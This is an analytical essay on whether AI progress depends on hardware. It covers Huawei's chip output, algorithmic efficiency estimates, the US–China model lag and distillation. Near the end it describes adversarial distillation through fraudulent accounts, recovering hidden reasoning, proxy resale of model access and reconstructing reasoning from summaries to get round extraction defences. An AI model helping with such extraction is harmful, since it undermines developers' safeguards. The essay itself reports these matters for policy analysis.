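Analysts have underestimated Huawei before. McGuire notes that the American government expected China to make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, a quarter of what Epoch AI now estimates for Huawei alone. In September 2025, Dylan Patel and colleagues dismissed slower types of memory as unsuitable for leading models and large-scale inference. Huawei then designed the 950PR around such memory and used that memory in half of its 2026 production. Patel and colleagues also pointed to new factories, apparently run by Huawei, whose combined output could exceed SMIC's. But even if the current estimate of Huawei's production is as far off as the government's was, Nvidia would make more than six times as much computing power as Huawei.

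CXMT's expansion is the best reason to expect rapid growth. Live Trading News reports that the company has begun small-scale production of HBM3E, the type of memory in Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In an optimistic scenario from Epoch AI, China's HBM capacity grows 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is half to three quarters of what Nvidia makes now, but no more than 18% of what Nvidia could make in 2028. The scenario assumes the Ascend 980 runs at 16 petaFLOP/s in FP4. Huawei now plans 28 petaFLOP/s with the same amount of memory, so the total could be considerably higher for developers who use FP4, though not for those who use FP8.

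Earlier launches help Huawei only modestly while the supply of HBM limits how many chips it can make. The 960DT is twice as fast as the 950DT but also has twice as much memory, 288 gigabytes instead of 144, so Huawei can make only half as many and gets the same total arithmetic speed. Total memory bandwidth does rise, because the 960DT's memory is 2.4 times as fast.

Huawei's chips have plenty of customers and data centres to go to. Tom's Hardware reports that the Chinese developer Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, has finished a one-gigawatt data centre that uses only domestic chips and has switched on part of it. Filling it with 910Cs would take almost 700,000 chips, nearly half of Huawei's production for 2026. DeepSeek's planned 160,000 950DTs would also go to Inner Mongolia, in a project that may eventually draw about a gigawatt. That is half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in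 2026, and equivalent to about as many H100s as Horinger has now. TechNode (2026) reports that the schedule depends on how many chips Huawei can produce. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, has said that the company cannot yet meet demand within China, and Tom's Hardware reports that it has shelved a full international launch for that reason.

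## Estimates of algorithmic efficiency: how fast the need for hardware falls

If methods improve quickly, a developer needs fewer chips each year to reach the same performance, and a shortage of chips matters less. Huang made this argument to Patel, saying that "great computer science" can still improve an algorithm's performance tenfold. His examples were mixture-of-experts models and new forms of attention, the step in which a language model relates each token to others in the text. He also said that China has 50% of the world's AI researchers and called them the country's fundamental advantage.

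Huang did not say how long a tenfold gain takes, but at the 25% a year he gave for Moore's law, it would take chips about ten years. Estimates of improvement in algorithms range from about twofold to 60-fold a year, so the same gain could take from seven months to three years.

### Fitting trends to published models

Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) gave one of the earliest estimates for neural networks, using image recognition. They rebuilt 15 popular models and found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, had fallen 44-fold. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* argues that such results depend heavily on the chosen performance target. Better methods seem to add little if an early model can reach the target with a little more computing, but they seem to explain nearly all the progress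 if the target is so hard that the same model might need an astronomical amount.

The standard figure for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on standard tests of text prediction and fitted a formula of this form:

prediction error = A / (effective parameters)^α + B / (effective training tokens)^β

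A, B, α and β are constants. The effective numbers of parameters and tokens are the real numbers multiplied by factors that grow steadily each year to account for better methods. Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the product of the two growth factors is the gain in efficiency. In the preferred version of the fit, the compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). That is a 2.7-fold gain each year, usually rounded to three.

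From 2014 to 2023, such a trend compounds to a gain of about 22,000-fold. The physical computing used in training grew about a million-fold over the same years, and Ho and colleagues attribute 60% to 95% of the improvement in prediction to that growth. Huang's statement that most advances came from algorithms is hard to reconcile with this record, although the data end in 2023 and cover only pretraining.

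Nothing in the dataset directly shows a saving of 22,000-fold, or even 10,000-fold. Developers also improved their methods and increased their budgets at the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, written by a co-author of the 2024 study, points out that the formula also assumes all developers have equally good methods at any given date, which is clearly false. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower.

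A second study led by Ho replaced text prediction with a broader measure of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 1,324 scores to place 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They then related each model's capability to the computing used to train it:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much capability rises with computing, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. Estimating k requires models of different sizes trained in the same way. Three families from Meta (Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1), with four models in each, had enough data. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The computing needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

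Small errors in k have large effects because k is in the exponent. The estimated gain is fourfold a year using Llama 2 alone and 20-fold using Llama 3.1, and the full range is from no gain to 50-fold. The study's results support Huang's position more than those of the previous study did. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, so by the central estimate better methods and data produced a little over half of the progress, though the share could be anywhere from about a fifth to nine tenths.

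The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. It uses a simpler method. For each level on an index of ten benchmarks, it finds the models that reached that level with less training compute than any before them, and draws a line through them. Between 2023 and 2025, the compute needed to reach a given level fell 16-fold a year on the median line and almost 60-fold a year on a weighted average. The author's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

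The trend lines range from a twofold yearly fall in the computing needed at one capability level to a 30,000-fold fall at another. A critic commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that two models trained with unusually large amounts of computing, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had distorted the result. Removing both reduced the average from 57-fold to 44-fold but left the median at 16-fold, so the median deserves more trust. The critic still thought the method overstated progress, but agreed that threefold a year was too low for catch-up progress.

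### Why the estimates differ

| Estimate | What it compares | Yearly fall in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | text prediction after pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold (1.8–6.3) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | benchmark scores of leading models, leaving out distilled ones | 6-fold (1–50) |
| MIRI | cheapest model at each benchmark level, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |
| Epoch AI | informal best guess for all stages of training | 10-fold (2–50) |

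Much of the spread between estimates comes from measuring different things. MIRI measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly the computing needed to repeat an earlier developer's result falls. Frontier progress is how much further better methods take a leader with the same computing. Catching up should be faster because a follower knows the goal is achievable, may know how the leader reached it, and can sometimes use distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs). The faster rates are therefore relevant to how soon China could match an existing American model, but are of little use for estimating how soon it could overtake the leader.

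The estimates also differ in which stages of training they include. The 2024 study covers only pretraining, while benchmark scores also reflect later stages that teach models to reason at length before answering. By one estimate, the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. But these models write much longer answers, so the extra compute needed for inference offsets some of the saving in training.

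The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model scored higher with roughly a tenth of the training compute. If that pace continued, the compute needed for training would fall about 40-fold a year. Yet the newer model costs more to use, because its price per token is similar and it generates many more tokens in its answers. A developer short of chips for inference would gain much less from it than the training figures suggest.

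*The Price of Progress* measured the cost of running models rather than training them. It found that the price of a given benchmark performance fell five- to tenfold a year, or about threefold after setting aside competition and cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) notes that this threefold gain agrees closely with two other well-known figures: a halving of training compute every eight months, and a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The agreement offers limited reassurance because the threefold figure doesn't measure training efficiency.

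### Removing innovations one at a time

Fitting a trend gives an overall rate but does not identify which innovations produced it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify them with ablation experiments. They took a small modern language model, replaced one component with an older version, retrained it, and measured how much more computing it needed to reach the same prediction error. The components included the optimizer, the way the model encodes word order, and the functions that keep its internal numbers in a workable range.

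Most of these innovations improved efficiency less than twofold. Multiplying all the separate gains, including the change of basic design described below, gives 21.7-fold, but a model with all of them was only 7.9 times as efficient as the older design, so the benefits evidently overlap. Even with generous allowances for sparse models, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens, the total stayed below 100-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

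Gundlach and colleagues then tested whether the gains depend on scale. They trained LSTMs, the leading type of language model before 2017, and transformers, the design behind nearly all current ones, at sizes from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower error, which takes a larger training run. But the improvements made to transformers after 2017 reduced computing by about the same proportion at every size tested.

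They identified one more innovation whose value grows with scale, a better rule for dividing computing between parameters and training data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised developers to use most of any extra computing for more parameters. Two years later, DeepMind found that parameters and training data should grow at the same rate. The first rule is named after the paper's lead author, Kaplan, and the second after DeepMind's Chinchilla model. The Kaplan rule wastes little computing in small runs and more in large ones.

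To estimate the total gain by 2023, Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to runs of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

| Source of the gain, 2012–2023 | Saving in computing |
|---|---|
| Transformers instead of LSTMs | 352-fold |
| Chinchilla balance instead of Kaplan's | 3.7-fold |
| Everything that does not depend on scale | 2.6-fold |
| All combined | about 3,360-fold |

The combined gain is equivalent to 2.1-fold a year. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors add up. In runs of 10^16 FLOP, the total gain over the decade could be 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would bring over ten years.

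A little algebra explains why such innovations need hardware. Suppose the avoidable part of the error falls as C^(−p) with the old method and as C^(−q) with the new one, where C is the training compute and q is larger than p. If the new method matches an old run of size C, its saving is

saving = constant × C^(1 − p/q)

If q is a third larger than p, the saving grows with the fourth root of C, so it becomes ten times as large each time the old run grows 10,000-fold. Suppose two developers both use the new method, but one has ten times as much computing as the other. To match their models with the old method, the developer with more computing would need 10^(4/3), or about 22, times as much as the other. The same gap in hardware therefore makes a larger difference to performance under the new method.

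This handicap is severe for a university group working at a millionth of the frontier's scale. It is much milder for a country or company at a tenth of that scale, because the leader's saving in this example is only about twice the follower's. Scale dependence therefore weakens the case that small groups can catch up through clever methods, but large Chinese developers could still do so.

The extrapolation is bold because the trend has to hold for five orders of magnitude beyond the LSTM runs, which used less than 10^17 FLOP. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers but little effort on LSTMs, and a better-tuned LSTM might close some of the gap. However, the scale-dependent changes still provided most of the gain in sensitivity tests that made the difference between the two trends 25% larger or smaller.

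The measured rate also depends on which algorithm is used as the baseline. Suppose developers keep building larger sparse transformers without inventing anything new. Their efficiency appears to improve by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, because the runs are getting larger, but their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays twofold, so the measured growth rate is zero. Some of the algorithmic progress that Huang offers as an alternative to more hardware may therefore be a delayed benefit of hardware growth.

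### Better data instead of better algorithms

If efficiency improves tenfold a year, it should have risen about a million-fold in the nearly six years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI finds a gain that large hard to explain by design alone, since the two models use fairly similar algorithms, and suggests that most of it came from better training data.

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge makes the fullest case that gains credited to algorithms come mostly from better data. Developers once trained on largely uncurated web pages, but they now filter and rewrite their data, generate new text with other models, and choose the mixture to suit the tasks they care about. Millidge sees more genuine change in algorithms recently, including the Muon optimizer and new forms of attention, but he still finds the effects of algorithms and data hard to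 separate. Reinforcement learning, for instance, began to work partly because better data had made models good enough to solve some problems before that training started.

Dwarkesh Patel and Han ran a more direct test in September 2026. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* compares model designs from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, a recent open model, using datasets from 2019 to 2025. The oldest dataset has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users recommended, while the newest consists of pages from across the whole web that a trained classifier picked as likely to improve a model. The results suggest that better data contributed more than better designs, though Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that the work on models mattered much less.

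A developer with little hardware may gain more from better data than from algorithms whose benefits depend on scale. Such a developer can download a public dataset that someone else used a lot of compute to filter. But generating training text requires inference with a strong model, and leading American developers spend billions of dollars on data, much of which they keep private. Better data can also explain why capabilities improved in the year before Epoch AI's analysis even though training compute grew little, an improvement that is hard to attribute to scale-dependent algorithms.

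### Making up a tenfold deficit

Suppose a developer has a tenth of the leader's hardware, the share that Patel cited for China, and can obtain no more. The time it needs to reach today's frontier is

years = ln(deficit) / ln(yearly gain in efficiency)

At threefold a year, a tenfold efficiency gain takes ln 10 / ln 3, or 2.1 years. The leader can use the same improved methods, so its hardware also becomes ten times as productive in that time. If the physical computing used in its largest runs keeps growing 4.5-fold a year, roughly the pace from 2010 to 2024, it also increases about 23-fold. The leader's effective compute is then more than 230 times what it was when the follower started.

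A follower that expands as quickly as the leader does much better:

years behind = ln(deficit) / ln(yearly gain in efficiency × yearly growth in computing)

With threefold efficiency gains and 4.5-fold hardware growth, the follower reaches each new frontier level about 11 months after the leader. This delay stays constant as long as these rates and the tenfold deficit do not change. The table gives the delay for other rates of efficiency gain.

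| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time to today's frontier with fixed hardware | Constant delay if both sides' hardware grows 4.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 40 months | 13 months |
| 3-fold | 25 months | 11 months |
| 6-fold | 15 months | 8 months |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 6 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 5 months |

Better algorithms therefore shorten the delay without reducing the ratio of computing power. Whether a delay of several months matters depends on the use. Patel was concerned that American companies needed time to repair their software before a Chinese developer had a model similar to Claude Mythos Preview, and even one month is valuable for that purpose. The delay may matter very little to a company that only wants a competent coding assistant.

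The calculation assumes that the follower learns the leader's methods immediately. If the follower learns them six months late, those months add to the delay. The calculation also assumes that efficiency gains are independent of scale, an assumption that favours the follower.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Efficiency gains have two effects that help to explain who benefits from them. The access effect is that reaching a given level of performance takes less computing over time, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a developer with a fixed amount of computing can reach a higher level than before. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) introduced both concepts for training data, and *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) applied them to computing.

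The access effect can be very large. The biggest training run known in October 2024 used about 10^26 FLOP, enough to occupy roughly 29,000 H100s for 100 days at 40% utilization. If efficiency tripled each year, about 3,200 H100s could produce an equally capable model in the same time two years later. At MIRI's median rate, about 110 would be enough. If efficiency improves at anything like these rates, restricting chip sales is a weak way to keep anyone from reaching a fixed capability for long.

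The performance effect preserves the leader's advantage. In Pilz, Heim and Brown's model, the developer with the most computing power reaches a new capability first. Further gains in efficiency let a developer with a moderate budget reach the same capability later, but by then those gains have taken the leader well beyond it. Dangerous capabilities would therefore tend to appear first at the best-equipped developers, who would have some time to study them before others caught up.

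Efficiency can still reduce the advantage of more hardware in some markets. If customers only need a model that can translate a contract correctly, additional capability brings the leader little benefit. Where customers always want the best model, as they might in cyber defence or scientific research, the leader can keep using its extra computing power to win sales.

### Computing as an input to research

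Huang's argument assumes that researchers can compensate for weaker chips. Patel replied that researchers need chips to do their work. He told Huang that American developers say a lack of computing power holds them back, and the founder of DeepSeek and the leaders of Alibaba's Qwen team have said the same. Researchers have to train models to test new ideas, and small tests may mislead them. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who worked on pretraining OpenAI's GPT-4.5, said that many innovations look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Conversely, a method that shows only a modest benefit in a small model may be very valuable in a large one, and a developer without enough hardware might discard it.

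If two countries have the same number of researchers but one has a tenth of the other's computing power, each researcher there can run a tenth as many experiments of a given size. Careful planning will offset part of that disadvantage, but it is unclear how much.

Huang said that Chinese researchers invent extremely smart algorithms because their computing is limited. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues the reverse, that most of the clever innovations would not have happened if computing had never become cheaper, because researchers could not have afforded the necessary trial and error. Shortages would instead have pushed them into small manual adjustments of no lasting value, the commenter writes. Both claims depend on what would have happened with a different supply of computing, and historical trends cannot settle them because the number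 of researchers and the amount of computing grew together.

The same dispute arises over automated AI research. Some researchers expect that AI systems able to improve their own algorithms could set off a software intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle of self-improvement that needs little new hardware. The usual models relate progress to research effort:

efficiency = constant × (cumulative research effort)^r

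Doubling the total research done so far multiplies efficiency by 2^r. If r is above 1, each round of automated research brings a more than proportional improvement in the systems doing the research, so progress accelerates, whereas if r is below 1, the gains shrink with each round. Published estimates of r range from below 1 to above 1.

Epoch AI finds errors in both directions in estimates of r. Many assume that efficiency improves only threefold a year. If the real rate is nearer tenfold, the same research effort has achieved more, and r should be higher. But the models also credit researchers with gains that may have come from larger training runs, as the evidence on transformers suggests, which would make r too high. Some models include the computing used for experiments, but none that Epoch AI knows of counts the growing size of training runs as a source of efficiency. The author now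 considers an explosion less likely but still possible, because automated researchers might find methods that work well at small scale or make progress through better data.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers an extreme model of the bottleneck. Economists usually multiply the quality of algorithms by training compute to get capability, so a leap in algorithms raises capability at once. In the extreme model, better algorithms help only if the developer has enough compute to use them; otherwise, the developer has to wait for more hardware. The article describes as conclusive the evidence that past progress favoured large scales. That seems too strong, given how far Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate, but even a partial bottleneck would make a large stock of chips valuable to automated researchers too.

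Huang's argument therefore depends less on the number of researchers than on the number who can test their ideas. A Chinese team can adopt published results from better-equipped laboratories without repeating all their failed experiments. It has to run more experiments itself if leading American developers keep their best methods secret, or if it wants to get ahead of them.

### When efficiency increases demand

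When computing gets cheaper, people may use AI more, so the number of chips in use doesn't necessarily fall. Economists call this a rebound effect. Suppose a new method triples the number of answers a chip can produce, and the price of an answer falls by two thirds. The provider needs a third fewer chips if customers ask twice as many questions, but two thirds more if they ask five times as many.

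Between 2014 and 2023, developers' use of physical computing for training grew even faster than algorithmic efficiency, which is consistent with a strong rebound. This does not prove that efficiency caused the increase, since investors were also putting far more money into AI. But developers clearly used better algorithms to train more capable models rather than to buy fewer chips.

Recent conditions in the chip market look similar. Patel said that Nvidia had been more than tripling the computing power it supplied each year, and Huang replied that demand still exceeded supply. Dylan Patel reported that the H100 was rising in value. This is better evidence than Huang's claim, because Huang sells the chips and a three-year-old chip would normally lose value as faster ones appear.

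A rebound is less likely when the goal is fixed. A government that wants one model able to find serious flaws in software needs fewer chips to train it each year, and has no reason to retrain it just because training has become cheaper. But if the government wants to run as many copies as possible, each efficiency improvement makes every additional chip more useful.

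## Comparisons of developers with unequal hardware

Comparing American and Chinese developers is close to a natural experiment on whether AI progress depends on hardware. Both groups train similar kinds of model and read much of the same research, but since 2022 American export controls have restricted the chips that Chinese developers can buy. Chinese models trail American ones by only about half the time that would be expected if progress depended on hardware alone.

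### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

DeepSeek released V3, a sparse language model, in December 2024. A month later it released R1, a version trained to reason at length before answering. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* recounts that Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day after investors heard that training had cost only $6 million. DeepSeek trained V3, the model underlying R1, on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, although Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) credits R1 to Chinese chips.

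The $6 million is the rental value of a single training run. In its technical report, DeepSeek counted 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about 57 days on the whole cluster, and priced them at $2 each. DeepSeek said this excluded earlier research and test runs. Buying the chips at the H100's price of $30,000 each would have cost about $61 million. DeepSeek later put the cost of the extra training that turned V3 into R1 at $294,000, which also covered only computing.

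DeepSeek used several techniques to keep costs low. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so processing 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A dense model of the same size would have needed 18 times as much. DeepSeek also did most of the matrix multiplication in FP8, and overlapped communication with computation because the H800 has slower links than the H100. Multi-head latent attention compresses the cache of earlier tokens. For reinforcement learning, DeepSeek compared each attempt with the average of other attempts at the same problem, which avoids training a second large model to evaluate the attempts.

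According to Fortune (2025), Gregory Allen of CSIS concluded that these innovations were real and that some were "genuinely new", though American developers had found others independently. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, against perhaps 4 × 10^25 for OpenAI's o1. The o1 figure is a guess, and the two models performed similarly only on some benchmarks. DeepSeek also benefited from following OpenAI, because o1 had already shown that training a model to reason was worthwhile.

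DeepSeek still wanted more hardware. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. In its December 2025 paper on V3.2, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower world knowledge to less training compute, and said it planned to use more. V4-Pro followed in April 2026 with 1.6 trillion parameters, more than twice as many as V3. Daily Maverick reports that, in DeepSeek's own tests, V4-Pro outperformed every other open model on world knowledge.

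### How far behind Chinese models are

The most systematic measurement uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale using Ho and colleagues' framework. Epoch AI reports that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Individual scores are uncertain. In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6, a difference of 7.4 points, but the confidence interval for GPT-5.2 alone was 8.4 points wide.

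The gap seemed to narrow in July 2026, when the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Dagens PS's *Kinas AI-utvecklare knappar in* calls it China's largest model so far and reports Moonshot's claim that it beat several leading American models at programming and agentic tasks. Shortly afterwards, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that China's lag had fallen from between six and ten months in 2025 to about four months in some cases, based partly on another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, doing well in tests of hacking ability. But Live Trading News' *United States vs China* (2026) reports that a joint American and British assessment found K3 well below the newest American models at hacking.

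By November the gap looked wider again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which also combines benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. The article suggests that the lag could reach nine months, though a recent change to the index's tests had slightly lowered Chinese scores.

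The gap looks much smaller on some benchmarks. Rogelberg (2026), reporting in Fortune on Stanford University's AI Index, wrote that China had nearly closed it. That conclusion relies on Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one. In March 2026 the best American model was rated 1,503 and the best Chinese model 1,464. This is often described as a gap of 2.7%, but the percentage means little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead means that voters prefer the higher-rated model about 56% of the time. Epoch AI notes that they prefer GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5-mini by the same margin. Two models can therefore be this close on Arena and still differ greatly in knowledge or in how well they do difficult work.

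Scores that developers report for their own models call for similar caution. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, against 83.8% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* points out that nobody had independently verified the result and that Mythos was still comfortably ahead on other measures.

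Some earlier forecasts gave hardware too much weight. In late 2024 the newsletter Interconnected put China one to two years behind and expected the gap to widen by 2026 as Blackwell chips reached American developers. Yet in mid-2026, estimates of the gap were as short as four months.

### Converting a hardware ratio into a time lead

The Institute for Progress estimates that leading American developers have 16 times as much computing for training as Chinese ones, including what Chinese developers rent abroad. It calculated from the past relationship between computing and capability that this should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months, but the observed lead is about 6.5 months. The institute attributes the difference to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another model.

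The 16-fold ratio makes sense only as a comparison of the computing power that leading developers can devote to training. It can't apply to the two countries' entire stocks of chips, because 16 times China's 4.6 million H100-equivalents would be 74 million, probably more than exist in the world.

The conversion into months uses the same formula as the delay for a follower with a tenth of the leader's hardware. If the leader has R times as much effective compute and both sides multiply theirs by g each year, the follower catches up after L years, when g^L = R, so

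lead in years = ln(R) / ln(g)

With R at 16 and a lead of 13 months, g is about 13. The standard growth rates give almost the same answer, since 4.5-fold growth in physical computing times a threefold gain in efficiency is 13.5. But the prediction is sensitive to the efficiency rate.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute | Predicted lead from a 16-fold ratio | Excess over the observed 6.5 months |
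|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 9-fold | 15 months | 9 months |
| 3-fold | 13.5-fold | 13 months | 6 months |
| 6-fold | 27-fold | 10 months | 4 months |
| 16-fold | 72-fold | 8 months | 1 month |
| 37-fold | 167-fold | 6.5 months | none |

The last two rows are poor estimates of progress without distillation, because rates that high measure catch-up progress, which already includes whatever followers gain by copying. The sixfold rate excludes distilled models and is the fairer alternative to the threefold rate. Using it would reduce the remaining effect attributed to distillation from six months to four.

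The institute worked with the Epoch index, for which an equivalent formula is

lead in years = k × ln(R) / yearly rise in capability

where k is the gain in capability from each unit of ln(compute). With the averages from Ho and colleagues, a k of 0.168 and a yearly rise of 0.55, a 16-fold ratio gives a lead of ten months. The Llama 2 models alone imply a lead of 13 months, the same as the institute's figure, while Llama 3.1 alone implies six, which would leave nothing for distillation to explain.

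Other analysts assume slower growth. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage in computing with a lead of one to two years. That implies growth of three- to tenfold a year, at which a 16-fold advantage would equal a lead of 14 to 29 months.

A seven-month lag is now nearly twice as large a gap in capability as it was before April 2024, because progress has sped up. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index has grown 90% faster since then than in the two years before.

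### What distillation can contribute

A developer collects the outputs by sending the other model many questions and recording its answers and, where possible, its reasoning. Developers often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. CNAS (2026) distinguishes this authorised use from adversarial distillation, which takes a rival's capabilities without permission.

In early 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of adversarial distillation. *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, by Wildeford and Bearman, reports that Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for roughly 13 million of the exchanges. Anthropic later accused Alibaba of 151 million exchanges in three months. China has rejected the accusations, and Anthropic is a competitor that wants tighter restrictions.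 Even if its counts are right, they do not measure how much the resulting models improved.

DeepSeek's own experiments are more informative. The company trained smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on R1's answers, with the following results on two mathematics tests and one graduate-level science test.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
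| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The apparent saving from distillation depends heavily on the test. A model with a fifth of R1's active parameters lost fewer than five points on MATH but more than 20 on the other two tests. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the computing needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, but less than tenfold. A follower still needs the hardware for reinforcement learning, because a model has to learn some skills by its own trial and error.

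The Institute for Progress's estimate is similar. 80,000 Hours describes the effect as equivalent to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. That figure follows from the formula, because if distillation halves the lead, the 16-fold ratio falls to its square root, four, whatever the growth rate. The agreement with Epoch AI is also weaker support than it seems, because both estimates draw on the R1 experiments.

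Interconnected is more sceptical, calling adversarial distillation only a shortcut to useful training data. Better data explains much of the progress credited to algorithms, so such a shortcut could still substitute for a great many chips.

However much distillation helps, it is better for catching up than for leading. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned the company's AI division from distilling other developers' models, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. Chinese media reported that he thought distillation could keep closing the gap but would make it hard to overtake. If the ban holds, comparing ByteDance's models with those of Chinese rivals that distil would be a useful test of this, because all face the same export controls.

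### Other reasons for the short lag

According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, followers benefit from the leader's work in other ways too. They can adopt methods that others have already tested, and they can buy training data and practice environments much more cheaply by waiting a few months after vendors first sell them. ChinaTalk therefore suspects that followers gain somewhat more than the 6.5 months credited to distillation.

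The idea that Chinese researchers invent faster is a less convincing explanation. DeepSeek publishes its methods, so American developers can use them too, and Epoch AI argues that American developers probably have the best researchers because they can pay more.

Uncounted smuggled chips could shorten the expected lead. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts its central estimate at 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents through 2025, roughly a third of China's computing power, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, China would have nearly 50% more computing power than the central estimate implies. With 13-fold yearly growth, that would shorten the predicted lead by less than two months. Uncounted chips could explain the whole difference only if Chinese developers had four times as much training compute as Epoch AI believes.

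The 16-fold ratio already includes rented chips, but they matter to individual training runs. According to 80,000 Hours, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers. At the usual eight chips per server, they had about 2,400 chips, more than DeepSeek used for V3. Live Trading News also mentions accusations that Moonshot trained partly on restricted American chips in countries such as Thailand. China's embassy denied the accusations.

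Release dates probably make the lag look shorter than it is. Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds two months to Epoch AI's average for this reason. A true lag of nine months would leave only four months to explain, which is equivalent to Chinese developers having 2.3 times as many chips instead of four times as many.

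How each country divides its chips also matters. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected China to be only three to six months behind even if America had five times as much computing power. It reasoned that capability depends on how much computing power a single project can use. By the group's figures, Google had about 15% of the world's advanced computing power, OpenAI 5% to 10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. China had 15% in total, so a national project with two thirds of the country's chips could match or exceed OpenAI's computing power.

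One hardware ratio and one measured lag are not enough to separate all these influences. A shorter lag could come from faster efficiency gains, more distillation, uncounted chips or late American releases, and many combinations of these fit the same 6.5 months. The two groups also differ in revenue. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. Money buys researchers and data as well as chips, and better models bring in more money, so revenue is both a cause and an effect of model quality. Epoch AI considers xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 probably inefficient for their size, which suggests that even among American companies, a large cluster does not guarantee the best model.

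### Closing two routes at once

Events in late 2026 could have provided a better test, because American companies and regulators began to cut off some of these advantages. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for signs of extraction. According to Anthropic, early evidence suggests that the new defences left distillers with 90% to 99% less data. OpenAI's testers once recovered hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts but now succeed in less than 1%.

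Developers can get around some of the limits on learning from a rival's model. ChinaTalk describes a grey market that resells access to Claude through foreign proxies, and research in which a model learned to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, an answer and a short summary. Customers can also see an agent's actions when it edits files or runs tests on their computers. A rival can train on those actions, check the resulting code automatically and continue with reinforcement learning.

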